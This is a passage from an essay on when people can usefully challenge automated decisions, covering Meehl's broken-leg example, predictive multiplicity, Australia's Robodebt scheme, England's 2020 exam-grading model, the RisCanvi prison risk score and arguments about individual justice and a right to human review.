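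Unrecorded facts may not account for all of that 30%. Alur and colleagues say an expert may also be reading the same X-ray by a rule that none of the models could express. An earlier paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), says an expert can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. So a lender that compares its loan officers' average accuracy with its model's won't learn whether the officers have anything to contribute.

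### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that a formula doesn't take into account. In his 1957 version, from *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, a sociologist has a formula that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion score to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and any sensible sociologist would disregard the formula.

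Meehl also explained why the formula left out broken legs. They are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's 750 cases. A column for them would have recorded the professor's injury, but it would have been useless because he was outside the range of those cases, and the sociologist had no data from which to estimate the column's weight. The sociologist can do without past cases because he knows that going to the cinema requires getting about, which is hard with a broken leg.

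Cen and Raghavan write that a judge who learns that a defendant has dependents can take this into account, whereas most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. That is less true now, because a language model can read a letter about a broken leg, though someone still has to send it.

The standard reply to Meehl's example is *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They accepted that people can recognise exceptions that a formula misses, but argued that people see too many of them. When clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and were free to override it, they did worse overall than if they had always followed it, because their mistaken overrides outnumbered the good ones.

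A few mistaken overrides can make an observer less accurate than the formula. Suppose the formula predicts that 100 people will go to the cinema, and 90 of them do. Three of the ten who stay at home have broken legs. An observer who overrides the formula only for those three is right about 93 people. Another observer also overrides it for twelve people who look tired, but only two of them stay at home. That observer gains two correct predictions and loses ten, so is right about only 85 people. If both kinds of error matter equally, a fact justifies an override only if the formula is wrong about most of the people the fact applies to.

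A broken leg is a strong reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go out for the evening, because a doctor can confirm the injury and its effect on the evening is close to certain. The impression that a loan applicant "seemed evasive on the phone" is a weaker reason, since it is hard to check and nobody knows how strongly it predicts default. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but said this still needed proper study.

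The studies comparing clinicians with formulas are less damaging to the case for human review than they may seem. In some of them, the clinicians worked from the same test results as the formula, so they had no chance to find a relevant fact it lacked. A reviewer who finds a new employment contract when checking a challenged loan decision does have such a fact. However, people who have been refused a loan have an incentive to present weak excuses as exceptional circumstances, and a sympathetic reviewer could easily accept too many of them.

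### Which outliers a reviewer could recognise

Reviewers are most likely to improve on an automated decision when they know a relevant fact that was never recorded, because the software can't take it into account. They need proof of the fact, such as a signed contract for a new job, and they need to know what information the model already used. If the form recorded the salary from the new job, the score may already reflect it, and the reviewer would then be counting the job twice. The fact must also be significant enough to move the applicant past the decision threshold.

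A reviewer can fairly easily recognise someone outside the range of the training data, but only if the lender provides that range. The nurse's file shows her twelve moves, but not that the training data stopped at four. Even with the range, the reviewer learns only that the data doesn't support the 99.9% estimate, which is no reason to think that she will repay. To judge whether she will, the reviewer would have to look at other evidence, such as her bank statements and why she moved so often.

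When someone belongs to a rare group, the reviewer needs to know how many similar people were in the training data and how often the model was wrong about them. If the model misjudges half of all seasonal workers, the reviewer should give its output little weight when a seasonal worker complains, but the same model may work well for another group that is just as small. Few reviewers could guess which groups the model misjudges, though one who has worked with seasonal workers might suspect a problem before anyone measures it.

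A change in the population is the hardest kind of difference to recognise from individual cases. One borrower with an employment gap who would have repaid does not show that the population has changed, because the old model also predicted that some such people would repay. The lender has to compare recent predictions with recent outcomes across many borrowers. It has no outcomes for the people it refused, so it may have to rely on applicants with employment gaps whom it approved anyway.

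## Design assumptions that a single case can expose

Binns and Gallo's other reason for expecting valid challenges is that people build these systems and could have built them differently. Someone who objects to a design choice may be an ordinary applicant with no missing fact to supply, because the complaint is about how the system uses the facts it already has.

At least six kinds of choice are open to dispute:

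- *The target*, which is what the system predicts. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a selective US university whose model predicted whether applicants would be admitted, judging by past decisions, and not how well they would do in their degrees.
- *The labels*, which are the records that stand for the truth in the training data. If a model learns from re-arrests, a former prisoner whom the police arrest by mistake counts as a reoffender.
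- *The input variables.* The Finnish lender scored applicants on their mother tongue but not on their income.
- *The categories.* The ICO mentions gender classifiers that recognise only two genders and so have no correct label for a non-binary person.
- *The threshold.* A lender could refuse everyone above an 8% risk of default, or everyone above 10%.
- *The belief that the input data are correct.* A benefits agency may treat the dates an employer gave the tax office as the dates on which someone actually worked.

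Lee and colleagues defend the university's target by arguing that the score was only meant to help officers decide where to focus, and that the university wanted more from a class than good grades. An applicant could reply that a model trained on old decisions will repeat old prejudices. Both positions are reasonable, and an accuracy figure can't settle the disagreement because accuracy here means agreement with the old decisions.

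### One age band or twenty

The ICO's main example is a developer who sorts ages into bands such as 20 to 39. The ICO says that with narrower bands, people of different ages may get substantially different predictions, but it gives no figures.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants of each age from 20 to 39 and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 8%. The risk falls evenly from 14% at age 20 to 4% at age 39. If the developer puts all the applicants in one age band, everyone gets the average risk of 9% and the lender refuses them all. If the developer treats each year of age separately, the risk is 8.2% at 31 and 7.7% at 32, so the lender accepts everyone aged 32 or over.

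| Design | Ages accepted | People accepted | Of these, would default | Refused, but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One band, 20–39 | none | 0 | 0 | 1,820 |
| Two bands, 20–29 and 30–39 | 30–39 | 1,000 | 64 | 884 |
| One band per year of age | 32–39 | 800 | 47 | 1,067 |

Splitting the band in two helps people in their thirties, but it also lets in 200 applicants aged 30 and 31 whose risk is above the lender's limit.

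There is a respectable reason for using wide bands. With only 50 past borrowers of each age, a true risk of 8% means about four defaults, and by chance there could easily be two or six. The measured risk would then be 4% or 12%. A band of 20 ages has 1,000 past borrowers, which gives a much steadier figure. (A developer could also fit a line through all the ages and avoid bands altogether. That works well here only because the invented risk falls so evenly.)

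Suppose a 35-year-old challenges her refusal. The risk at her age is 6.1%, well within the limit, but she can't show this with a payslip or a letter from her employer. She needs the lender's default figures by age, which she has probably never seen.

The 35-year-old is also in the same position as every other applicant aged 32 to 39. When a reviewer approves the nurse who moved twelve times for agency contracts, the lender doesn't need to change its model, because the reason applies only to her. But if a reviewer approves the 35-year-old because the age band is too wide, the same reason applies to 799 other people. Reversing only her refusal leaves the fault in place, and the lender will refuse next month's 35-year-olds too.

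### Equally accurate models that disagree

The year-by-year model was more informative than the single band. But often several designs are about equally accurate overall and still lead to different decisions about the same person. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity*.

One example has 100 cases, which could be past borrowers who answered two yes/no questions. Each of the four possible pairs of answers came from 25 people. Those who said yes to exactly one question repaid, and the rest defaulted. A classifier that gives points for each answer and compares the total with a threshold must get at least one of the four groups wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. Four such classifiers reach 75%, and each misjudges a different group. So for every borrower, one of the four best classifiers of this type is wrong and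 the other three are right.

There is a limit to how far two such models can differ. If they give opposite answers to a yes/no question about someone, one of them must be wrong. So if the best model has an error rate of R, and its rival's is at most ε higher, they can disagree about at most

2R + ε

of the cases. The benefits classifier that was right about 97.94% of claims could disagree with an equally accurate rival on no more than 4.12% of them. If both models were wrong 30% of the time, they could disagree about 60% of people.

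Marx and colleagues then compared models for predicting reoffending, using real records of US defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had collected these records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial prediction tool. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of the defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one model within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best model.

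The choices that separate such models can seem trivial. Lee and colleagues built two admissions models from the same variables with the same method, but trained one on one year of applications and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate, yet they put 73.2% of 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average gap was about one and a half tenths, so many of these disagreements were small.

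In this case, the choice of training years seems to have had little effect on who got in. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant. Among applicants whose scores differed, seeing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The officers used the score as one of many pieces of information, and the university had no cut-off. If it had automatically rejected everyone below a certain decile, the choice of training years would have decided some applications. The result also leaves room for a modest effect, since the margin of error extends to an increase of about one percentage point, a quarter of these applicants' admission rate of about 4%.

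How common this problem is depends on the system. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained 78 similarly accurate models on prison records from Catalonia. The models gave different weights to the same facts, but two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been higher because of their extra requirements, such as ruling out any model in which progress in prison could raise someone's risk score.

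### What agreement between models leaves untested

An organisation can look for people whose result depends on the choice of model. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend training many comparably accurate models and calculating a *conflict ratio* for each person:

conflict ratio = the number of models in the minority ÷ the number of models.

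If 70 models accept an applicant and 30 refuse, the conflict ratio is 0.3. It ranges from 0, when the models all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act asks providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall, and they argue that the conflict ratio is one way to do this. An organisation could send people with a high ratio to a human reviewer.

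A high conflict ratio undermines the claim that the data required a refusal, since an equally good reading of the same data would have led to acceptance. It doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. It may mean that the available data can't settle the case, as with the borrowers whose future defaults nobody could predict.

A low ratio is easier to misread. In a simulation, Frohnapfel and colleagues gave half of the cases random 50/50 labels, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5. They missed much of the conflict when they trained 10,000 models on the same data and varied only the technical settings. They found far more when they trained 200 models, each on a fresh random sample of the data. The ratio captures only the disagreement that comes from choices the developer thought to vary.

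Developers who vary the data sample and the settings usually keep the target and the labels fixed. If the labels are re-arrests, every model learns from the same mistaken arrests, and all of them may agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses methods that adjust models' predictions to bring them closer together. (A *Rashomon set* is a collection of about equally good models.) These methods remove some arbitrary differences in applicants' results, but they can't correct an assumption that all the models share.

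### Robodebt and the even spread of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on an assumption that anyone with irregular work could have disputed. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to claim back welfare payments. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated the automated version that began in 2016, and his report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), explains how it worked.

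Centrelink, the agency that paid the benefits, calculated people's entitlements fortnight by fortnight. The tax office normally had only an annual income total for each job. The system compared that total with the income people had reported to Centrelink, and if the two differed, it sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures online. If someone didn't answer, or left gaps, the system divided the annual total evenly over the period the employer said the person had worked, a method officials called averaging.

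Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (These rules and amounts are invented, and simpler than the real ones.) She truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives $6,500. Her former employer has mistakenly told the tax office that the job lasted all year.

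1. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
2. It applies this figure to the fortnights in which she claimed. Someone earning $1,000 would lose half of $900, so her benefit should have been $50 instead of $500.
3. It concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and issues a debt of $5,850.

She owes nothing. In its early months, the scheme would also have automatically added a 10% fee of $585 if she hadn't replied to the letters.

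The system produced this debt by assuming that the employer's dates were right and that she earned the same amount each fortnight. With the right dates, it would have spread the $26,000 over the 13 fortnights in which she worked and found no debt. But correct dates don't help people whose hours change. One man worked casual shifts as a security guard and said he claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, not realising that the system would average it, and received a debt of $3,777.43. Centrelink later reduced the debt to zero.

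Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Few of these people were outliers by the previous section's standard, since working for part of the year is common among people who claim unemployment benefits.

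The department in charge of Centrelink had warned in its own guidelines that averaging over twelve months would give an incorrect result for someone who had worked for only part of the year and was entitled to a full payment at other times. The guidelines allowed staff to use an annual figure only after every other way of finding the actual income had failed. Under the older process, officers investigated about 20,000 cases a year and wrote to employers for payroll records if the claimant couldn't supply enough evidence. The department planned about 783,000 investigations in 2016–17, and it saved labour by leaving claimants to find the evidence themselves, often for jobs they had held five or six years earlier.

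One complainant, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, moved house and claimed benefits, but the tax data wrongly showed that she had worked there for the whole financial year. In 2016, after she didn't respond to the first letter, the system issued a debt of $5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment and sent in bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked all year. A debt collector then demanded the money. By her account, another officer told her that nothing could be done without payslips and a separation certificate, although she had already tried to get them and the business had changed hands several times.

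In January 2017 someone reassessed the case manually and cut the debt to zero. The information needed to do this had been in Centrelink's own files since December 2010, when it contacted her employer and confirmed the date she stopped working.

Glenn describes four other complaints in which staff reduced a debt after getting better information. Together, the five debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210. He chose the cases from complaints, so they don't show how inaccurate debts were in general. The department couldn't say either, because it had never modelled how many debts averaging would make too high or too low.

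Even Glenn's investigation did not challenge the central assumption. He was satisfied that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and he recommended clearer letters, more help with evidence and a slower rollout. But in 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

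### The 2020 exam grades

In England, the disputed assumption was that a school's pupils would do about as well as its previous pupils had. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel the summer exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade that teachers thought each pupil would have achieved in each subject and a ranking of the pupils from best to worst. In larger classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but not the teachers' grades.

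Ofqual published the method in an interim report that August. For each grade, the model calculated the share of the class that should receive it:

P = C + r(q − p).

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The term q is the share predicted for this year's class from national data, given the class's earlier exam results, and p is the corresponding prediction for the school's previous classes. The term r is the share of pupils whose earlier results were available. If this year's class had the same earlier results as previous ones, q and p were equal, and the school got the same distribution of grades as before. The model then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

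For example, an exceptional pupil might be in an A-level class of 20 at a school where nobody has recently got above a B in her subject. Her teachers expect an A*, the top grade, and rank her first. In this example, 40% of pupils nationally with earlier results as good as hers get an A*, while the rest of her class has almost no chance of one and resembles the school's previous classes. She therefore raises the class's predicted share of A* grades by 40% ÷ 20, or two percentage points. C is zero for an A*, so P is about 2%, or 0.4 of a pupil in a class of 20. A simple allocation rounds that down to no A*, and she gets the best grade available, probably a B.

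The real model also turned the shares into marks and set national grade boundaries, but it never used her essays, mock exams or teachers' view of her grade. Her earlier results counted only as one-twentieth of her class's, and ranking first could get her only the best grade the class was due. The ranking could not show whether she was far ahead of the next pupil.

Ofqual wanted to keep grades comparable with other years, and it had reason to think teachers' predictions were generous overall. Past results are a fairly good guide to a large school's overall performance, but a poor guide to what its best pupil can do. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed. A school could appeal by arguing that its past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils, but a pupil couldn't appeal alone.

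Four days later, the authorities abandoned the approach for everyone. Pupils received their teachers' grade, or the model's if that was higher, and the share of top grades rose by about ten percentage points. This replaced one disputable assumption with another, since pupils with cautious teachers now got lower grades than equally good pupils with optimistic ones.

The exceptional pupil was an outlier too, at least compared with her school's previous pupils. An exception would have helped her but left the same ceiling on the best pupil at every other school with a similar record. The two reasons Binns and Gallo gave can therefore apply to the same person, and who counts as an outlier depends partly on how a system compares people.

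### The same choices in a trained model

Neither Robodebt nor the exam model was a modern machine-learning system. Robodebt did arithmetic that anyone could check by hand, and Ofqual's statisticians wrote their formula themselves. But people who train a classifier also choose its target, labels and inputs, and the algorithm learns only within those choices. A fraud classifier that received annual income but no fortnightly figures could treat a part-year worker much as Robodebt did, even if no line of its code divided by 26. A reviewer would then find the assumption harder to locate than Robodebt's staff did.

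RisCanvi, a risk score used in Catalan prisons since 2009, was trained on data. It estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from 43 characteristics, such as education and age at first crime, and rates that risk low, medium or high. Staff consider the rating when they assess parole requests. Singh and Castillo rebuilt the training data from 17,542 releases and tested RisCanvi against their own models.

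RisCanvi's labels show how hard it can be to define reoffending. It counts people as reoffenders if they receive a new prison sentence and begin serving it within five years. But courts are slow, and some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo needed several rounds of corrections from justice department researchers before their software applied the legal rules correctly. Some other tools use re-arrest data instead, which is easier to collect but includes people who were never convicted.

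Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. It was right about 71.5% of them, hardly better than a score that called everyone low-risk. Their preferred alternative trained several models and gave each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produced. It was right about 71.2%. The two systems made very different mistakes, though:

| | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged |
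|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Lowest score from several models | 31.1% | 27.8% |

RisCanvi missed roughly 460 reoffenders and wrongly flagged about 70 other people. The alternative missed about 170 and wrongly flagged about 370. Which system is better depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to hold someone who wouldn't have. That judgment would decide whether the system flagged a few hundred people who did not reoffend.

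RisCanvi's most serious weakness is that it missed 84% of reoffenders, but no prisoner would have complained about that, just as borrowers rarely contest a loan they got by mistake. An organisation will usually discover assumptions that wrongly favour people only if it checks outcomes itself. Bad labels are also hard to expose through a single challenge, because a prisoner can dispute his own score but can't see how the developers labelled the thousands of former prisoners whose records were used to train the model.

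Singh and Castillo also favour using the lowest score because prisoners and staff usually cannot see the scoring rule, let alone find an equally good model that would have given a lower risk. The lowest-score policy automatically gives every prisoner the benefit of such a model, and Singh and Castillo call it "a built-in appeal". They accept that it misses more reoffenders than their other models did, and a prison service might reasonably decide that it misses too many.

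### When a reviewer has to apply the rule

A reviewer can check whether staff applied a rule correctly without asking whether the rule makes sense. In the age-band example, the reviewer sees that the applicant is 35, that the risk for her band is 9%, and that the limit is 8%, so the refusal follows the rule. If the reviewer must confirm any decision that follows the rule, the refusal stands, however carefully the reviewer reads the file.

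Something similar happened to another of Glenn's complainants, Ms D. She had three casual jobs and suspected that the system had averaged her income, so she asked for a reassessment. She said that she received a text message at two o'clock the next morning saying the original decision stood. A specialist recalculated the debt only after she handed in her payslips and asked again. Using her actual earnings instead of the average reduced it from $2,203.24 to $332.21. The system went on averaging the income of people who had no payslips to hand in.

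Reviewers should not set aside a rule just because they dislike it. Applicants in the same position should get the same answer, but if one loan officer thinks the 8% limit is too strict and approves people at 9% while a colleague refuses them, the result depends on who picks up the file. A reviewer who thinks an age band is wrong should therefore be able to refer the problem to someone who can change it for everybody, rather than having to choose between an unexplained exception and a decision that makes no sense.

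Even a reviewer with the power to question the rule may change only one case. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against Centrelink's decisions, ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the government continued the scheme. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. The following year it decided to reduce to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging, including debts that had never been challenged. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-instance rulings and creating a system to alert senior officials to tribunal cases with wider significance. It also recommended that agencies record the basis for their assumptions when they plan such schemes, and open their algorithms to independent experts.

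## Whether a person is owed a judgement on their own case

Suppose a lender can spend a sum of money either on better data for its classifier, which would prevent 300 wrongful refusals a year, or on reviewers, who would correct 100. If only the number of errors matters, the lender should buy the data. An applicant who still demands a review has to argue that the lender owes them a judgement on their own case, even if more applicants are wrongly refused as a result.

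### Individual justice and equity

Reuben Binns, who wrote the ICO's posts with Gallo, develops such a reason in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). He describes *individual justice* as the idea that a decision-maker should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

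A model can't provide individual justice, however detailed it is. Some computer scientists call a model "individually fair" if it gives similar people similar results. Binns argues that such a model still generalises about groups, because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded details. Adding details only makes the groups smaller. Individual justice would require a decision-maker who can consider kinds of information or lines of reasoning that nobody planned for.

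If someone claims a benefit after the deadline, a human reviewer can ask why, learn that the claimant's child was in hospital, and consider whether the deadline was meant to apply in such a case. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he defines strictly as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

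The idea that people are owed a judgement on their own case is much older than classifiers. Aristotle wrote that there are things about which "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms", and that human behaviour is one of them. His remedy was *equity*, which corrects the law where it fails because it is general. The judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had foreseen the case. *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Stein's review of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's 2003 book of the same name, traces this concern from Plato and Aristotle through Roman law to the English Court of Chancery. A speaker in Plato's *Statesman* admits that nobody can tailor a general rule to each individual, but calls it a disgrace not to do so where possible.

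Equity is less demanding than individual justice in the strict sense. A judge who applies equity follows the general law in ordinary cases and departs from it only where it doesn't work as intended. In the hospital case, she can keep other late claimants in mind while asking what the deadline is for and whether refusing this claim would serve that purpose.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose something close to equity for data-driven rules. They argue that an organisation may not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because the rule is accurate overall. Before the organisation harms someone by applying the rule, it must take due care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the care it owes rises with the risk of harm. When that risk is high, it should start by presuming that the person is an exception.

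They base this partly on dignity, in the sense of respect for what is particular about each person. But courts have used "dignity" to support so many conflicting claims that Cen and Raghavan think it is too vague to apply by itself. They ask an organisation to consider three factors instead:

- *Harm* is what the decision could do to the person.
- *Individualisation* is how far the rule takes the person's relevant circumstances into account.
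- *Uncertainty* is the doubt about the prediction, including doubt that no further information could remove.

Individualisation isn't enough without the other two. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the official used every fact available at birth, confinement would be indefensible, because too much of what will shape the child's conduct hasn't happened yet.

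They give no formula for weighing the factors, but decision theory supplies a simple one. Let p be the probability that a person will do what the organisation fears, such as defaulting or missing a court date. Let h be the harm of acting against someone who wouldn't have done it, and b the harm of failing to act against someone who would. Acting against the person has the lower expected harm only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means

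p > h ÷ (h + b).

The more a wrongful decision hurts the person, the more certain the organisation has to be.

### A film, a loan and a bail decision

If a streaming service wrongly predicts that a subscriber would dislike a film, she misses an evening's entertainment at most. The service may have little data about her and be wrong half the time, but she can still search for the film herself. A cursory check of the system is enough here.

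Someone who is refused a loan can lose their home. A bank that refuses everyone above a 10% risk implicitly treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away a sound borrower, since h ÷ (h + b) is 10% when b is nine times h. That ratio may be right for the bank's balance sheet, but it leaves out most of what the applicant loses. A private lender probably doesn't have to accept much bigger losses for the applicant's sake. It is more reasonable to expect it to ask for a payslip before refusing. This costs the bank little, and in the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers it would have shown that half of them were within the bank's limit.

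In a bail decision, the harm is jail before any conviction. If detaining someone who would have come to court is four times as bad as releasing someone who won't, a judge should detain a defendant only if the probability that he won't come is above 80%. Suppose two defendants each have a score of 85%. One has missed five hearings and admitted that he didn't bother to come. The other has missed one, and nobody has asked why. If a call to the hospital showed that he was a patient that day, his probability of missing court might fall to 30%.

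The formula treats these two men alike, but Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, describes a principle that distinguishes them. Before deliberately harming someone, a decision-maker needs confidence that is *resilient* as well as high, meaning that little new information consistent with the present evidence would bring it below the threshold. The more harmful the act, the more resilient the confidence must be. On this view, the judge owes the second man the phone call before detaining him. If she learns from it that he was nowhere near a hospital, she may detain him.

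This makes the right more than a demand for a stricter threshold, because an organisation can set the correct threshold and still fail to make an easy inquiry that could change the result.

### Why the person need not prove an error

A defendant held in jail until his trial can never show that he would have come to court, so he would always lose if he had to prove that the prediction was wrong. Cen and Raghavan therefore don't require proof of error. They give the example of a rule that flips a coin for each person. The coin will give some people the right answer, but no court should use it for sentencing, and the people it gets right have the same complaint as everyone else. Conversely, a careful decision may be mistaken without violating anyone's right.

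The right also moves the burden of proof. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man challenged a prison sentence that a judge had imposed after consulting COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier. He argued that the use of the tool infringed his right to an individualised sentence. The state's supreme court rejected the appeal, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into his score. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden on him. He could check that the tool had his age right, but he would have needed the training data to show that its predictions were unsuitable for someone like him.

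Cen and Raghavan's proposal borrows its steps from US employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the organisation neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The organisation can answer that doing better would take significant resources or hurt other people disproportionately, and the person can then reply with a workable alternative. An applicant therefore can't cancel a decision just by claiming to be an exception. The proposal also allows an algorithm, rather than a human, to make the final decision if it handles uncertainty properly.

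### Human judgement also generalises

In his book, Schauer defends decisions based on generalisations that have statistical support. As Stein explains, he gives three main reasons. Such decisions are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, because people weigh facts in their own ways. They are cheaper, since testing every eighty-year-old driver would cost far more than setting a maximum age. And when everyone faces the same rule, people tend to see the result as fair. Schauer does, however, condemn some profiling, such as racial profiling, as generalisation without foundation.

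He also argues that assessments people think of as individual often rely on generalisations too. This is a serious problem for individual justice in the strict sense. A loan reviewer who approves someone because of a new employment contract relies on the fact that people with permanent jobs usually repay. Even Meehl's broken leg changes the prediction only because people with broken legs tend to stay at home. If reviewers couldn't generalise from other cases, they couldn't tell what any fact in a file meant for repayment.

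The strict version is more plausible when the decision isn't a prediction. Whether a child's illness excuses a late claim depends on what the deadline is for and what it is reasonable to expect of a parent. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) rejects the argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement, partly because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But even these decisions require comparing cases. If a sick child excuses one parent, it excuses every parent in the same position, and a reviewer who accepted the excuse only for the first would be doing that parent a favour.

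Jorgensen doubts that treating someone as an individual means personalising the decision. More personal treatment can leave people worse off and conflict with applying the law equally. In her account of criminal justice, people need to be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid the consequences. If that applied to lending, the Finnish applicant's complaint would be that he was marked down for his age, sex and mother tongue. The remedy would be to remove those factors from the score, which could be done without a reviewer.

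### Treating like cases alike

A reviewer who makes exceptions may make them for some people and not for others. The history of equity supports this worry. According to Schauer, equity proved arbitrary and unpredictable and had to return to more rule-based methods.

Americans had a similar argument about criminal sentencing. Congress wanted to limit judges' discretion because similar offenders were getting very different sentences, and the resulting guidelines calculated the term largely by formula. Schauer suggests that the guidelines may lead to fewer mistakes because they rely on a formula. Many judges hated them. In *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, Heller quotes the law professor Kate Stith and the judge José Cabranes, who complained that "the need is not for blindness, but for insight, for equity".

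Fixed sentences didn't get rid of discretion, though. Cen and Raghavan point out that mandatory sentences gave more power to prosecutors, who choose the charge and can threaten a severe one to obtain a guilty plea. When some states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict murderers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that courts must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence before imposing a death sentence. If an organisation abolishes review, its staff may likewise make exceptions informally, for instance by changing what they type into the form.

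The demand to treat like cases alike also goes back to Aristotle. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls it almost empty, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, and the maxim doesn't specify which ways count. A reviewer who gives different answers to two applicants with identical forms is still being consistent if the applicants differ in a relevant fact that the forms left out.

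Schauer's better argument for rules is that they are useful because they treat *unlike* cases alike. He says courts that follow precedent sometimes have to ignore even relevant differences for the sake of stability and predictability. A pass/fail exam similarly gives a brilliant script and a barely adequate one the same grade. A lender could reasonably say that it ignores some relevant facts so that applicants know what to expect. Foran (2022) argues in *The cornerstone of our law* that equality before the law means respecting people's moral equality, which doesn't require identical treatment in every case. Ignoring a small difference in income is compatible with that respect, but it is much harder to defend ignoring proof that someone never owed the debt the state is collecting.

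Binns himself worries that organisations may apply human judgement unevenly, making individual justice another benefit that only some people get. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives case studies in which the well-off get premium human representation in legal matters and a select few users of online platforms get human review of their posts.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 confident, well-advised applicants and 100 who have never challenged an institution. Forty of the confident applicants ask for a review, but only 10 of the others do. Reviewers correct half of the refusals they see, so 20 people in the first group and 5 in the second have their refusals overturned. Wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 175, and no applicant is worse off than without review. Abolishing review would not help the 95 people in the second group who are still without a loan. The lender could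 instead tell everyone how to challenge a refusal, or check a sample of uncontested refusals.

The answer is different if the organisation has a fixed number of places to give, because uneven review then harms people who took no part in it. When a council with 50 flats gives one to an applicant who complained, it has to leave out someone else on the list, who may have had an equally good case but never thought of complaining.

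### Huq's case for a better machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people have no general right to one. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

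Huq answers that an error doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged the person classified. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so accept that they will convict some innocent people. He thinks it depends on whether the system was flawed. If it was, the authorities owed that person a better system, and he thinks adding a human decision-maker would probably increase the number of errors. Reviewing cases one by one also takes time away from testing the software, so it could lower accuracy for everybody.

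Huq takes seriously the complaint that a model judges people by evidence about others. If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably believe, while out, that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees the blue screen can reasonably believe the same, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state holds people responsible for what they have done, because penalties that don't depend on conduct can't deter anyone. He denies that it matters for predictions such as those used in bail decisions, and adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the accused person's.

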